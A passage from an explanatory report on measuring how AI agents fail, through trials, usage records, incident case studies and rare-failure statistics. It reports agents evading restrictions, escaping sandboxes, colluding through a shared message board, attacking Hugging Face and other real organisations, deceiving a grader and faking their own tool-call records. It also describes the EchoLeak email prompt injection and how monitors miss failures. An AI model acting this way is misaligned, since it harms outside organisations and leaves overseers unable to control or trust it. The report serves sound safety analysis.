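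METR considers these results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from joining. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

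METR thinks the true time saving is likely larger than it measured, because the missing people and tasks are probably those for which AI helps most. It believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The 19% slowdown is still a sound result for those sixteen developers and the tools of early 2025, but no longer a good estimate for anyone using agents now.

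### What observation reveals best

Observation is well suited to finding out how much people rely on agents. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Someone who uses an agent that much may lose the habit, or eventually the skill, of doing the work without it. METR found evidence of the same reliance only because its experiment was spoiled by developers who wouldn't give up AI for half their tasks.

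Usage records can also reveal changes that a single test would miss. Stein found that the share of new MCP servers built with help from AI rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, ChatGPT users' tool calls in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. That figure overstates the growth in reliance if each request now triggers more calls, but a shop would still have reason to investigate if its agent suddenly made 98 times as many payments.

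Studying agents in real use may help safety most by revealing common failures that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. When its environment blocked it, the model often kept trying, whereas earlier models had usually stopped. It sometimes looked for ways around the restrictions. Existing tests had not revealed this behavior, and each step could pass a check that examined one action at a time.

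OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI found that when the model did better on the new tests, it also behaved more safely in use. Tests could therefore have caught the failures earlier, but OpenAI didn't know what to test for until it had seen them.

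### Why the records can mislead

Without a **comparison group**, it is hard to explain why something changed. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent may have improved, but the staff may also have become better at instructing it, or the tasks may have changed. No group of staff kept using the August version, so the figures aren't enough to separate these explanations. Claude also judged which tasks were hard and whether they had succeeded, which adds another source of error.

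**Unrecorded harm** is a different problem, because collecting more of the same records doesn't reveal it. If a coding agent introduces a security flaw that somebody exploits a year later, the record of the session shows only a finished task and a satisfied user. Anthropic can't see what happens to its customers' work after the tool call. At the shop, a customer whose honest claim the agent refused may shop elsewhere next time instead of complaining, so the mistake wouldn't appear in the shop's complaint count.

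Most of this evidence is also **self-reported**. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the agents they studied, choose what to measure and hold the data. Anthropic uses its findings to argue against rules that would require a human to approve every action. It may be right, but such rules would also make its product less convenient. Outsiders can't check the sessions behind the argument, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's own researchers couldn't inspect them by hand either. The companies do publish unflattering results, as OpenAI did about its long-running model, but outsiders don't know what they have left unpublished.

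Asking users directly also has problems. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's employees, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave lower estimates of the value than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may lean towards people with strong views about AI.

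Finally, a record of bad behaviour isn't enough to tell whether **the model or the harness** caused it. Rewriting the instructions made OpenAI's agents work around restrictions less often, so the instructions were evidently part of the cause. The remaining workarounds could have come from the model or from something else in the set-up. Good behaviour is just as hard to attribute. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This could mean that the model recognises when it is unsure, but Anthropic notes that product features such as a planning mode might also affect how often it asks. To identify the cause, researchers would have to change one component while keeping the others the same.

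### Releasing an agent in stages, at random

The shop could get a comparison group by releasing its new refund agent to a small share of customers first. A program randomly selects these customers and a second group of equal size that stays with the old agent. Both groups then contain about the same mix of honest customers and liars, and a courier strike would affect them equally. If the new agent makes more mistakes than the old one, and the difference is too large to be chance, the change of agent caused it. If the results are good, the shop can extend the new agent to more customers.

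Suppose each group makes 1,000 claims, one per customer, and a careful audit finds 3% wrong decisions with the old agent and 4% with the new one. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.03 × 0.97/1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96/1,000),

or 0.8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 0.6 points fewer mistakes to 2.6 points more, so the shop can't tell whether the new agent is worse. With 10,000 claims in each group, the interval would run from 0.5 to 1.5 points more, and the shop should keep the old agent.

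The shop also has to decide what to randomise. METR is considering assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Developers could no longer hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. The shop wouldn't learn much about its employee's reading habits by assigning customers at random, because she approves refunds from both agents and would carry her habits from one to the other. It would need to assign employees instead, and would learn very little if it had only three.

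People can also undo the random assignment, since some customers given the new agent will insist on speaking to a person. The shop should still count them in the new agent's group. Otherwise it would be comparing only the more patient customers with everybody else.

The audit will still miss a convincing lie, whichever agent paid the claim. A new agent whose mistakes are harder to spot would look better than the old one. The shop also still decides whether to publish the result, unless it commits to publishing beforehand or gives the data to an outside auditor. If the new agent has both a new model and a new harness, the comparison can't show which of them caused the extra mistakes. The shop could run four groups to test every combination of model and harness, but it would need more customers, and it still might not know why a particular customer received the wrong refund.

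OpenAI restored access to its long-running model in stages and did not describe any random assignment. It first replayed a small set of earlier situations, in which the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only some that OpenAI judged minor. It saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it began restoring access. Without a group working under the old safeguards at the same time, it is hard to separate the effect of the new ones from that of different tasks or more careful users. But OpenAI could hardly have left some staff with safeguards it knew to be inadequate just to have a comparison.

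## What incidents show about tests and observation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. This is the best documented of several recent cases in which an agent did something its operator had not intended. The same questions apply to each case: what the company had tested, which part of the system failed, what the records contained, who noticed the problem, and how long it took them to notice.

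### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a given software weakness. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and from the other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had turned off the safeguards that block high-risk cyber activity to measure the most the models could do. Two models took part in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that played a much larger role. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and never intended to release it.

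Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other. Impossible tasks gave persistent agents a reason to look for another way to pass, whereas the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified only distorted its scores.

The agents discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared service that supplied software packages, then used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on its servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They recognised that this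 was outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat.

ExploitGym's score could not have predicted any of this, because it only counts solved tasks. It might have counted cheating as skill. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers without solving the tasks. They believed the grader would check how they had got the answers, so instead of simply submitting them, they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

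### Warnings that didn't stop the run

OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before the breach. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

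A crash in the package service on 4 July triggered another alert. This time responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed the warnings or failed to act on them.

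OpenAI claims, plausibly, that the monitor it now runs on models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the people who received it let the run continue. The new monitor may therefore matter less than OpenAI's new rule that staff must pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

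Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that software using a language model to sort security alerts had flagged the intrusion. The company did not yet know whose model was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

Two days later, OpenAI received an alert about other agents' activity inside its systems. While investigating, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and that it had come across an OpenAI server's name in its own investigation. The two companies had to compare records to work out what had happened.

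### Reconstructing the attack from records

Three researchers, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. They checked how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that produced each one. METR estimates from this check that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many of the transcripts had small gaps.

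The records let the researchers describe how the agents organised themselves, which a benchmark score does not capture. One agent, for example, sent about a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods. Others took on experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the group.

But in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had faked part of the record of its tool calls. The fakes that METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR couldn't rule out more convincing ones that it had missed. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two reports may describe different copies of the logs. Either way, an investigator needs some record that the agent cannot change, such as the operating-system and network records that tools like AgentSpy collect.

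The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the researchers used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, with about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the researchers on purpose.

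Investigators had trouble getting models to analyse the evidence. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it ran a model with published weights on its own computers instead. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI removed the safeguards for it. A small business that relies solely on commercial models could be unable to analyse an attack on its own systems.

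OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigation would cover, and METR could investigate only questions that OpenAI agreed to. Those questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, or how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

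Despite so much evidence, the two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. The difference affects what to fix, because keeping the solutions off the internet would do little to stop agents that already had the answers and were trying to hide how they got them.

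### Incidents found by searching old records

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics refused it some information. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent got around the restriction and accessed both public and non-public files. Officials do not believe it reached any personal medical information. The portal's protection failed, and the agent should have accepted the refusal.

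OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, while investigating misaligned behaviour by its models, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. The agency took another five days to pass the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports delays in Canberra. OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the access. It had known about the access for the last 30 of those days, and better monitoring of the agent would not have shortened that part of the delay.

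After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all such tests that day, and identified all three incidents the next day. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in the transcripts for about three months before anyone looked for it.

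Claude's task in the tests was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a piece of secret information. According to the prompt, everything was simulated and Claude had no internet access. But Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines were online. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and Claude attacked that website when it had trouble reaching the simulated target.

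Here, a model's belief that it was in a test made it more dangerous, whereas researchers usually worry that evaluation awareness can hide bad behaviour. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published the package in a real public registry. The older Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued anyway, though in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The third, an internal research model, stopped once it realised its target was real.

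Anthropic considers these incidents more a failure of the harness and of its own operations than of the models. The internet connection and the false statement in the prompt support this view. Opus 4.7's behaviour supports it less, because by then the model had the information it needed to stop. Anthropic also warns against reading much into the differences between the three models, because they faced different situations.

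### Two failures in everyday products

Less is public about a case at Meta. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before someone caught it. They don't say what Meta had tested, which component failed or how the company noticed. Readers can't tell from this account whether good monitoring or luck kept the delay short.

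EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. An attacker could send an email with instructions that made the assistant pass on the user's sensitive files, without the user clicking on anything. The attack worked only because the assistant read messages from strangers, followed instructions in them, and had access to private files.

Researchers found EchoLeak by red-teaming the product after its release. Normal emails would not trigger the flaw, so monitoring ordinary use might have revealed it only after a criminal had exploited it. A company can therefore have good reason to keep red-teaming its own product after launch, even if monitoring has found nothing.

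### How long detection took

| Case | When it began | Who noticed, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July | About 2 days; 9 days for OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, on 11 August; it told Services Australia on 10 September | 54 days; 84 days for the agency |
| Anthropic's three organisations | April 2026 (earliest) | Anthropic, on 24 July; it notified them on 27 July | About 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
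| Meta's internal agent | March 2026 | Not public | 2 hours |
| EchoLeak | A flaw, with no known first attack | Researchers | None can be calculated |

METR reports that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Hugging Face's later account, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, says the agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days and describes about 17,600 recovered actions.

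Even a short delay in reviewing an agent's actions can be too long. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one part of a server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Mythos 5's malicious package was downloaded and run by 15 real systems in the roughly one hour before the registry's automatic security system removed it. A daily review of the logs would have come too late in both cases. How much a delay matters depends on how much harm the agent can do per hour.

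Delays were longest when the company running the agent had to search its old records. The affected organisations did not reliably notice either. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected in its cases, and neither had detected the intrusion.

### When the evaluation causes the harm

The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations in Anthropic's case all happened during evaluations. The Medicare case did too, according to TechRadar, though BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* describes it as a training exercise. None of the organisations had agreed to take part, and for them OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests were as real as any deployment. The tests therefore lacked the usual advantage of testing before release, which is that nobody outside the company is exposed. The objection that observation comes after the harm applied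 to these tests as well.

Tests of dangerous abilities are particularly risky because developers run them without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments after the breach, it ran the same kind of model with the harness and instructions from its coding product, and the tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its level in the evaluation. Anthropic also says that its normal safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both companies have an interest in reassuring customers, and neither claim has been independently checked. If they are right, these models were more dangerous to outsiders during the tests than they would have been as products.

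Such incidents are a reason to monitor a test as closely as a live product, and to check that the sandbox is closed before the first run. They are not a good reason to stop testing, since developers use the results to decide which safeguards a product needs. Anthropic now argues for holding test environments to the same security standard as any other system its models run in. This may make tests less realistic. An agent with no internet connection is safer to test, but it faces conditions unlike those it will work in, and may more easily recognise that it is being tested.

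### Why these cases can't be counted

Case reports rarely include a rate. Anthropic's is a partial exception, because six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But four of the six came from a single scenario, so they are not independent, and the review may have missed others. All of the runs took place without normal safeguards. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often a customer's agent will break into something.

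The delays in the table are also a biased sample, because they come only from incidents that somebody eventually found. The typical delay is probably longer than these cases suggest, perhaps much longer.

Some kinds of harm are also much more visible than others. A break-in at a well-known company makes the news, while a refund agent that wrongly turns down honest customers probably won't. Incident databases have the same bias. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists Anthropic's break-ins in its database as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026). It classified the case from a press article, and the press knew about it only because Anthropic had disclosed it.

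One disclosure can also lead to others. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published its incident, so the cluster of reports in July does not mean that agents became more dangerous that month. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly says that two disclosures in nine days show that the risk is real but don't establish a pattern across the industry. Counting incidents would also make the companies that search hardest and publish most look the worst.

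The early accounts may be wrong. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, lists several later corrections by the companies, including OpenAI's statement that the agents had also made limited use of four accounts on outside services. In the Medicare case, TechRadar reports that the agent may have affected three other government systems, but BOL News cites officials who said it had only used public information on those systems, with authorisation.

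Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were, so anyone who knows about the breach is likely to think that OpenAI's staff should have stopped the run on 27 June. A fair judgment of their decision would depend on how many similar alerts they had received and how many of those were harmless. OpenAI's claims about what its monitors would have caught also rely on hindsight, because it improved its searches after learning what to look for. A monitor that flags this attack in old records might also flag thousands of harmless runs.

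### Which cases a better test might have caught

Any answer is a judgement, since nobody can replay the events with a different test. But in most of the cases, the agent could not complete its task in the intended way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks, the Medicare portal rejected a request, and in two of Anthropic's three incidents Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target. Bühler and colleagues describe another case that OpenAI disclosed, in which agents had to build a spreadsheet using only local files. A fault kept them from reading each other's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-sharing service.

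A better test could plausibly have caught the Medicare failure. Testers could have given the whole agent a mock portal that refused some requests and had a weak spot, then watched whether the agent accepted the refusals. This test would have needed one agent, a short task and no real internet access. As with any test an agent may recognise, a pass would have been less informative than a failure.

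Such a test might also have shown that OpenAI's research model tended to work around obstacles. It probably wouldn't have predicted an attack by 700 agents, because that required a shared service through which they could communicate. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. The training records offered the best chance of an earlier warning. When OpenAI searched them after the breach, it found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased during training, which it could have discovered before starting the evaluation.

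For Anthropic's incidents, the most useful test would have been to check the sandbox by trying to open a public website from each test machine before the first run. Tests of the models might have shown that Opus 4.7 would continue after recognising a real target, but blocking the machines' internet access would have protected all three organisations whatever the models did.

Microsoft could plausibly have found EchoLeak before release by sending hostile emails to a complete copy of the assistant that had access to private files it could leak. Testing the model alone would have been less likely to reveal the flaw, because the danger came from what the assistant could read and send. But the researchers' success doesn't prove that an internal team would have thought of the same attack, given how many others it could have tried. Too little is public about the Meta case to say whether any test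 would have helped.

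## Rare failures, false alarms and delay

Reported incidents don't show how often an agent fails. The shop has to estimate that from its own tests and records, and the rarer the failure, the more runs it needs. Suppose the refund agent now handles 200,000 emails a month, each in a separate run. A run is bad if the agent pays out money wrongly or discloses a customer's data.

### What a clean test rules out

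The shop tests the agent on 3,000 emails and finds no bad runs. If each run independently goes wrong with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. At p = 0.1% that chance is about 5%, so the shop can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 0.1%. In general, n clean tests give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 200 bad runs a month. The agent may fail much less often, but this test can't show that. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the shop would need 30,000 clean tests. To be confident of averaging less than one bad run a month, it would need 600,000 clean tests, as many as the emails it receives in three months.

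Measuring a low rate takes more runs than ruling out a higher one. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth that size takes about 10 million runs.

The 3/n bound also assumes that testers notice every failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues were more cautious when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT responses. They assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This gave a threshold of about 0.003%, nearly seven times 3/n.

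Even the expected number of failures (the failure rate times the number of runs) depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a test that used 90 prompts and collected 9,000 responses from each model. The ratio between two models' failure rates changed with the definition of failure, partly because the broader definitions also counted gibberish.

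### Why 3,000 tests may count for fewer

The shop might produce its 3,000 tests by running 100 emails 30 times each. If failures depend mainly on what the email says, this is closer to a test of 100 emails, and the bound on the share of emails that cause failures is 3%, not 0.1%.

Failures often have shared causes. Kim and colleagues made about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. For each of the three models tested, they found a problem in which a single value accounted for between 81% and 86% of the failures. One model repeatedly made an unnecessary unit conversion when the recipe in the problem used one cup of water. A tester who left out such a value could miss most of the failures on that problem, though failures were less concentrated in some of the other problems.

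Drawing test emails at random from real ones helps because it makes each draw independent, even if the failures have a common cause. But real emails don't arrive at random. A faulty kettle might lead to 500 similar complaints in one week, and the agent might get all of them wrong. An average of 20 bad runs a month could therefore mean hundreds in one week and few or none in most months.

Software updates are another problem, because a clean test is evidence only about the version the shop tested. After the provider changes the model, or the shop rewrites the agent's instructions, some of the 3,000 results may no longer apply. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT typically varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI was updating the models' instructions during that time, which may explain some of the variation.

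Attackers undermine the calculation most, because they choose their emails and repeat whatever works. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make the requests more likely to succeed. One request, about spreading xenophobia, had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4. With the most successful rewording, the chance was 19%. If a fraudster finds a similarly effective wording for an email to the refund agent, the failure rate among ordinary customers can't be used to estimate how much he can steal.

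### Twenty bad runs among 200,000

Now suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, or 20 bad runs a month. A monitor reads every trace, catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Good runs | about 2,000 | about 197,980 | 199,980 |

Of about 2,018 alarms, 18 are real, or one in 112. Checking them all at five minutes each would take an employee about 168 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Someone who sees more than a hundred false alarms for every real one may well stop reading carefully, as the employee who approved refunds did.

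Reducing the false alarms would help more than catching the two bad runs the monitor missed. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the employee would have 218 alarms to check, still including the 18 real ones. The shop could also pass the 2,018 alarms to a second monitor with the same accuracy as the first. If the two monitors made unrelated errors, about 36 alarms would remain, 16 of them real. But two models reading the same trace are likely to misjudge some of the same unusual orders, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

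If the employee instead read a random 1% of all runs, she would do about the same amount of work. The chance of finding at least one of the 20 bad runs would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. For a 95% chance, she would have to read about 14% of all runs, or 28,000 a month. Random review is therefore a poor way to catch individual rare failures, though reading 1% of runs for a year would give her a 91% chance of finding at least one.

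Published figures can make monitors look better than they are. Researchers often summarise a monitor's accuracy as its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that when runs come from many tasks, a monitor can score well just by recognising which tasks are hard. If the refund agent fails more often on large claims, a monitor that flags every large claim will have a good AUROC, but it can't tell which large claims the agent got wrong.

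*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) reports evidence of this problem in coding agents. Bad runs were common enough to make retrying worthwhile, but existing predictors, which judge a run while it is still in progress, could hardly identify them. Detection is easier for the shop's monitor when it has the finished trace, but by then the money may be gone.

Acting on an alarm can also do damage. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a condition for when stepping in helps overall. If stepping in rescues a share r of the runs that would have failed and ruins a share d of those that would have succeeded, it increases the number of successes only if the failure rate is above d/(r + d). With 20 bad runs and 199,980 good ones a month, and r at 50%, stepping in rescues ten runs, so it has to ruin fewer than ten good ones.

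The condition gives a ruined good run the same weight as a failure, but for the shop a failure is usually worse. If an alarm only holds a refund until an employee has looked at it, about 2,000 honest customers wait a little longer so that the shop can stop 18 bad payments. That is worthwhile if a bad payment does more than about 111 times as much harm as a delay.

### Harm before the correction

How much the shop loses to a failure that it discovers through observation depends on three things:

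expected harm before correction = failures per day × days until correction × loss per failure.

Suppose an update makes the agent wrongly pay 1% of claims, at an average of 60 euros. That is about 67 failures, or 4,000 euros, a day. If the shop notices and fixes the fault within three days, it loses at most about 12,000 euros. If the update causes only 20 such failures a month, the shop loses 40 euros a day, or 1,200 euros over a 30-day delay. Observation can be good enough in both cases, because the frequent failure soon shows up in the records and the rare one does little damage before the shop notices it.

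The delay includes the time to notice the failure, decide what to do and fix it. In the incidents described earlier, noticing alone took from two hours to several months. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question, and the formula gives a partial answer. A weekly check adds three and a half days to the delay on average, which costs 14,000 euros for the frequent failure and 140 euros for the rare one.

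The quality of the monitor matters too. If it catches a share c of failures, there will be 1/c failures on average by the time it catches one, including the one it catches. That average is about 1.1 failures for the monitor that catches 90%. For a random review of 1% of runs, it is 100 failures, which would take five months and cost the shop 6,000 euros.

1/c can't be less than one, however good the monitor is. For harm that can't be undone, such as giving a customer's home address to a man she is hiding from, the shop should therefore calculate the chance that it happens at all, rather than an average loss per day. At a rate of 1 in 10 million runs, the chance that it happens at least once in a year of 2.4 million runs is about 21%.

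No affordable test could confirm that the rate is as low as 1 in 10 million, since that would take 30 million runs without a failure. A monitor that checks messages before the agent sends them and stops 90% of the dangerous ones would reduce the yearly chance to about 2.4%. Removing the refund agent's access to home addresses, which it probably doesn't need to do its job, would be better still.

### Worst case and usual case

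Each email an agent might receive has some probability of making it fail. Red-team testers search for the email with the highest probability, while people who observe the agent in use measure the average failure probability over all the emails customers actually send, so common emails count for more.

A tester might find a strange email that gets money out of the agent nine times out of ten, even though the agent's failure rate with real customers is 1 in 10,000. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that a red-team search doesn't measure how likely failures are, because it deliberately changes the mix of prompts. Williams and colleagues developed their method to estimate how common misbehaviour is, but they still consider stress tests crucial for unlikely situations.

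Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a search can also find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, or miss real ones because it looks in the wrong place. A rare but serious weakness matters more to the shop if people have a reason to look for it. Many people would look for an email that makes the agent pay out money, but few would look for one that only makes it write a refund letter in Latin.

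### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast rare failures from much smaller tests. They used the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a given prompt produces the bad behaviour. Because a model's answers to the same prompt vary, this probability shows how close the model came to failing better than a single harmless answer does. Results from Angell and colleagues suggest that the probability is often small but not zero. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took one answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they took 10,000.

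The forecast extends the trend among the riskiest prompts. Suppose the shop runs each of 1,000 emails many times and finds that the riskiest 1 in 100 have a failure probability p of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 1%. From the first threshold to the second, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of emails, the riskiest email in 10,000 will have a failure probability of about 4.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%.

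Jones and colleagues give each prompt a score of −ln(−ln p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each score is, then fit a straight line. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability for any single prompt in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they forecast misuse for 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, they were that close 86% of the time. Across all settings, however, the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.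 The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence of instructions, although a model can give the same instructions in many other words. The forecasts were also accurate in a smaller experiment that checked sampled answers for a keyword. Jones and colleagues then forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions. They caution that such answers may not match what a model does in open-ended situations.

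The method assumes that future prompts will come from the same mix as the test prompts and that attackers will not adapt. Jones and colleagues tested it only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test, though they think it could go further. The shop also has no fixed sentence whose probability it can calculate, so to measure failure probabilities near 0.1%, it would have to run each email thousands of times, or millions of runs for 1,000 emails. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the number of runs by stopping early on prompts that look safe.

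In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the forecast can fail badly on prompts from real users. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word, using prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they extended the trend from 250 prompts to only 2,050 and got a forecast that was too low by a factor of about 60.

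Forecasting rare failures by extending a trend line is accurate only if the line stays straight and the test includes the kinds of prompt that carry the highest risk. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in use will include about a hundred. If these failures can't be inferred from the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, no method of extending the trend can predict them.

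Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose retraining the model so that its worst failures fit the line. In a game where a model must never reveal a password, retraining reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst failures less likely. A developer could retrain its model this way, but a shop that rents its model couldn't. The training examples would probably have to include the rare kind of prompt.

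Angell and colleagues reported reliable forecasts using estimated probabilities of a harmful answer instead of the fixed sentence. Their test was easier because they forecast from 30% of their reworded requests to the other 70%. The second set was little more than twice as large as the first, and versions of the same request could appear in both.

### Testing the risky cases more often

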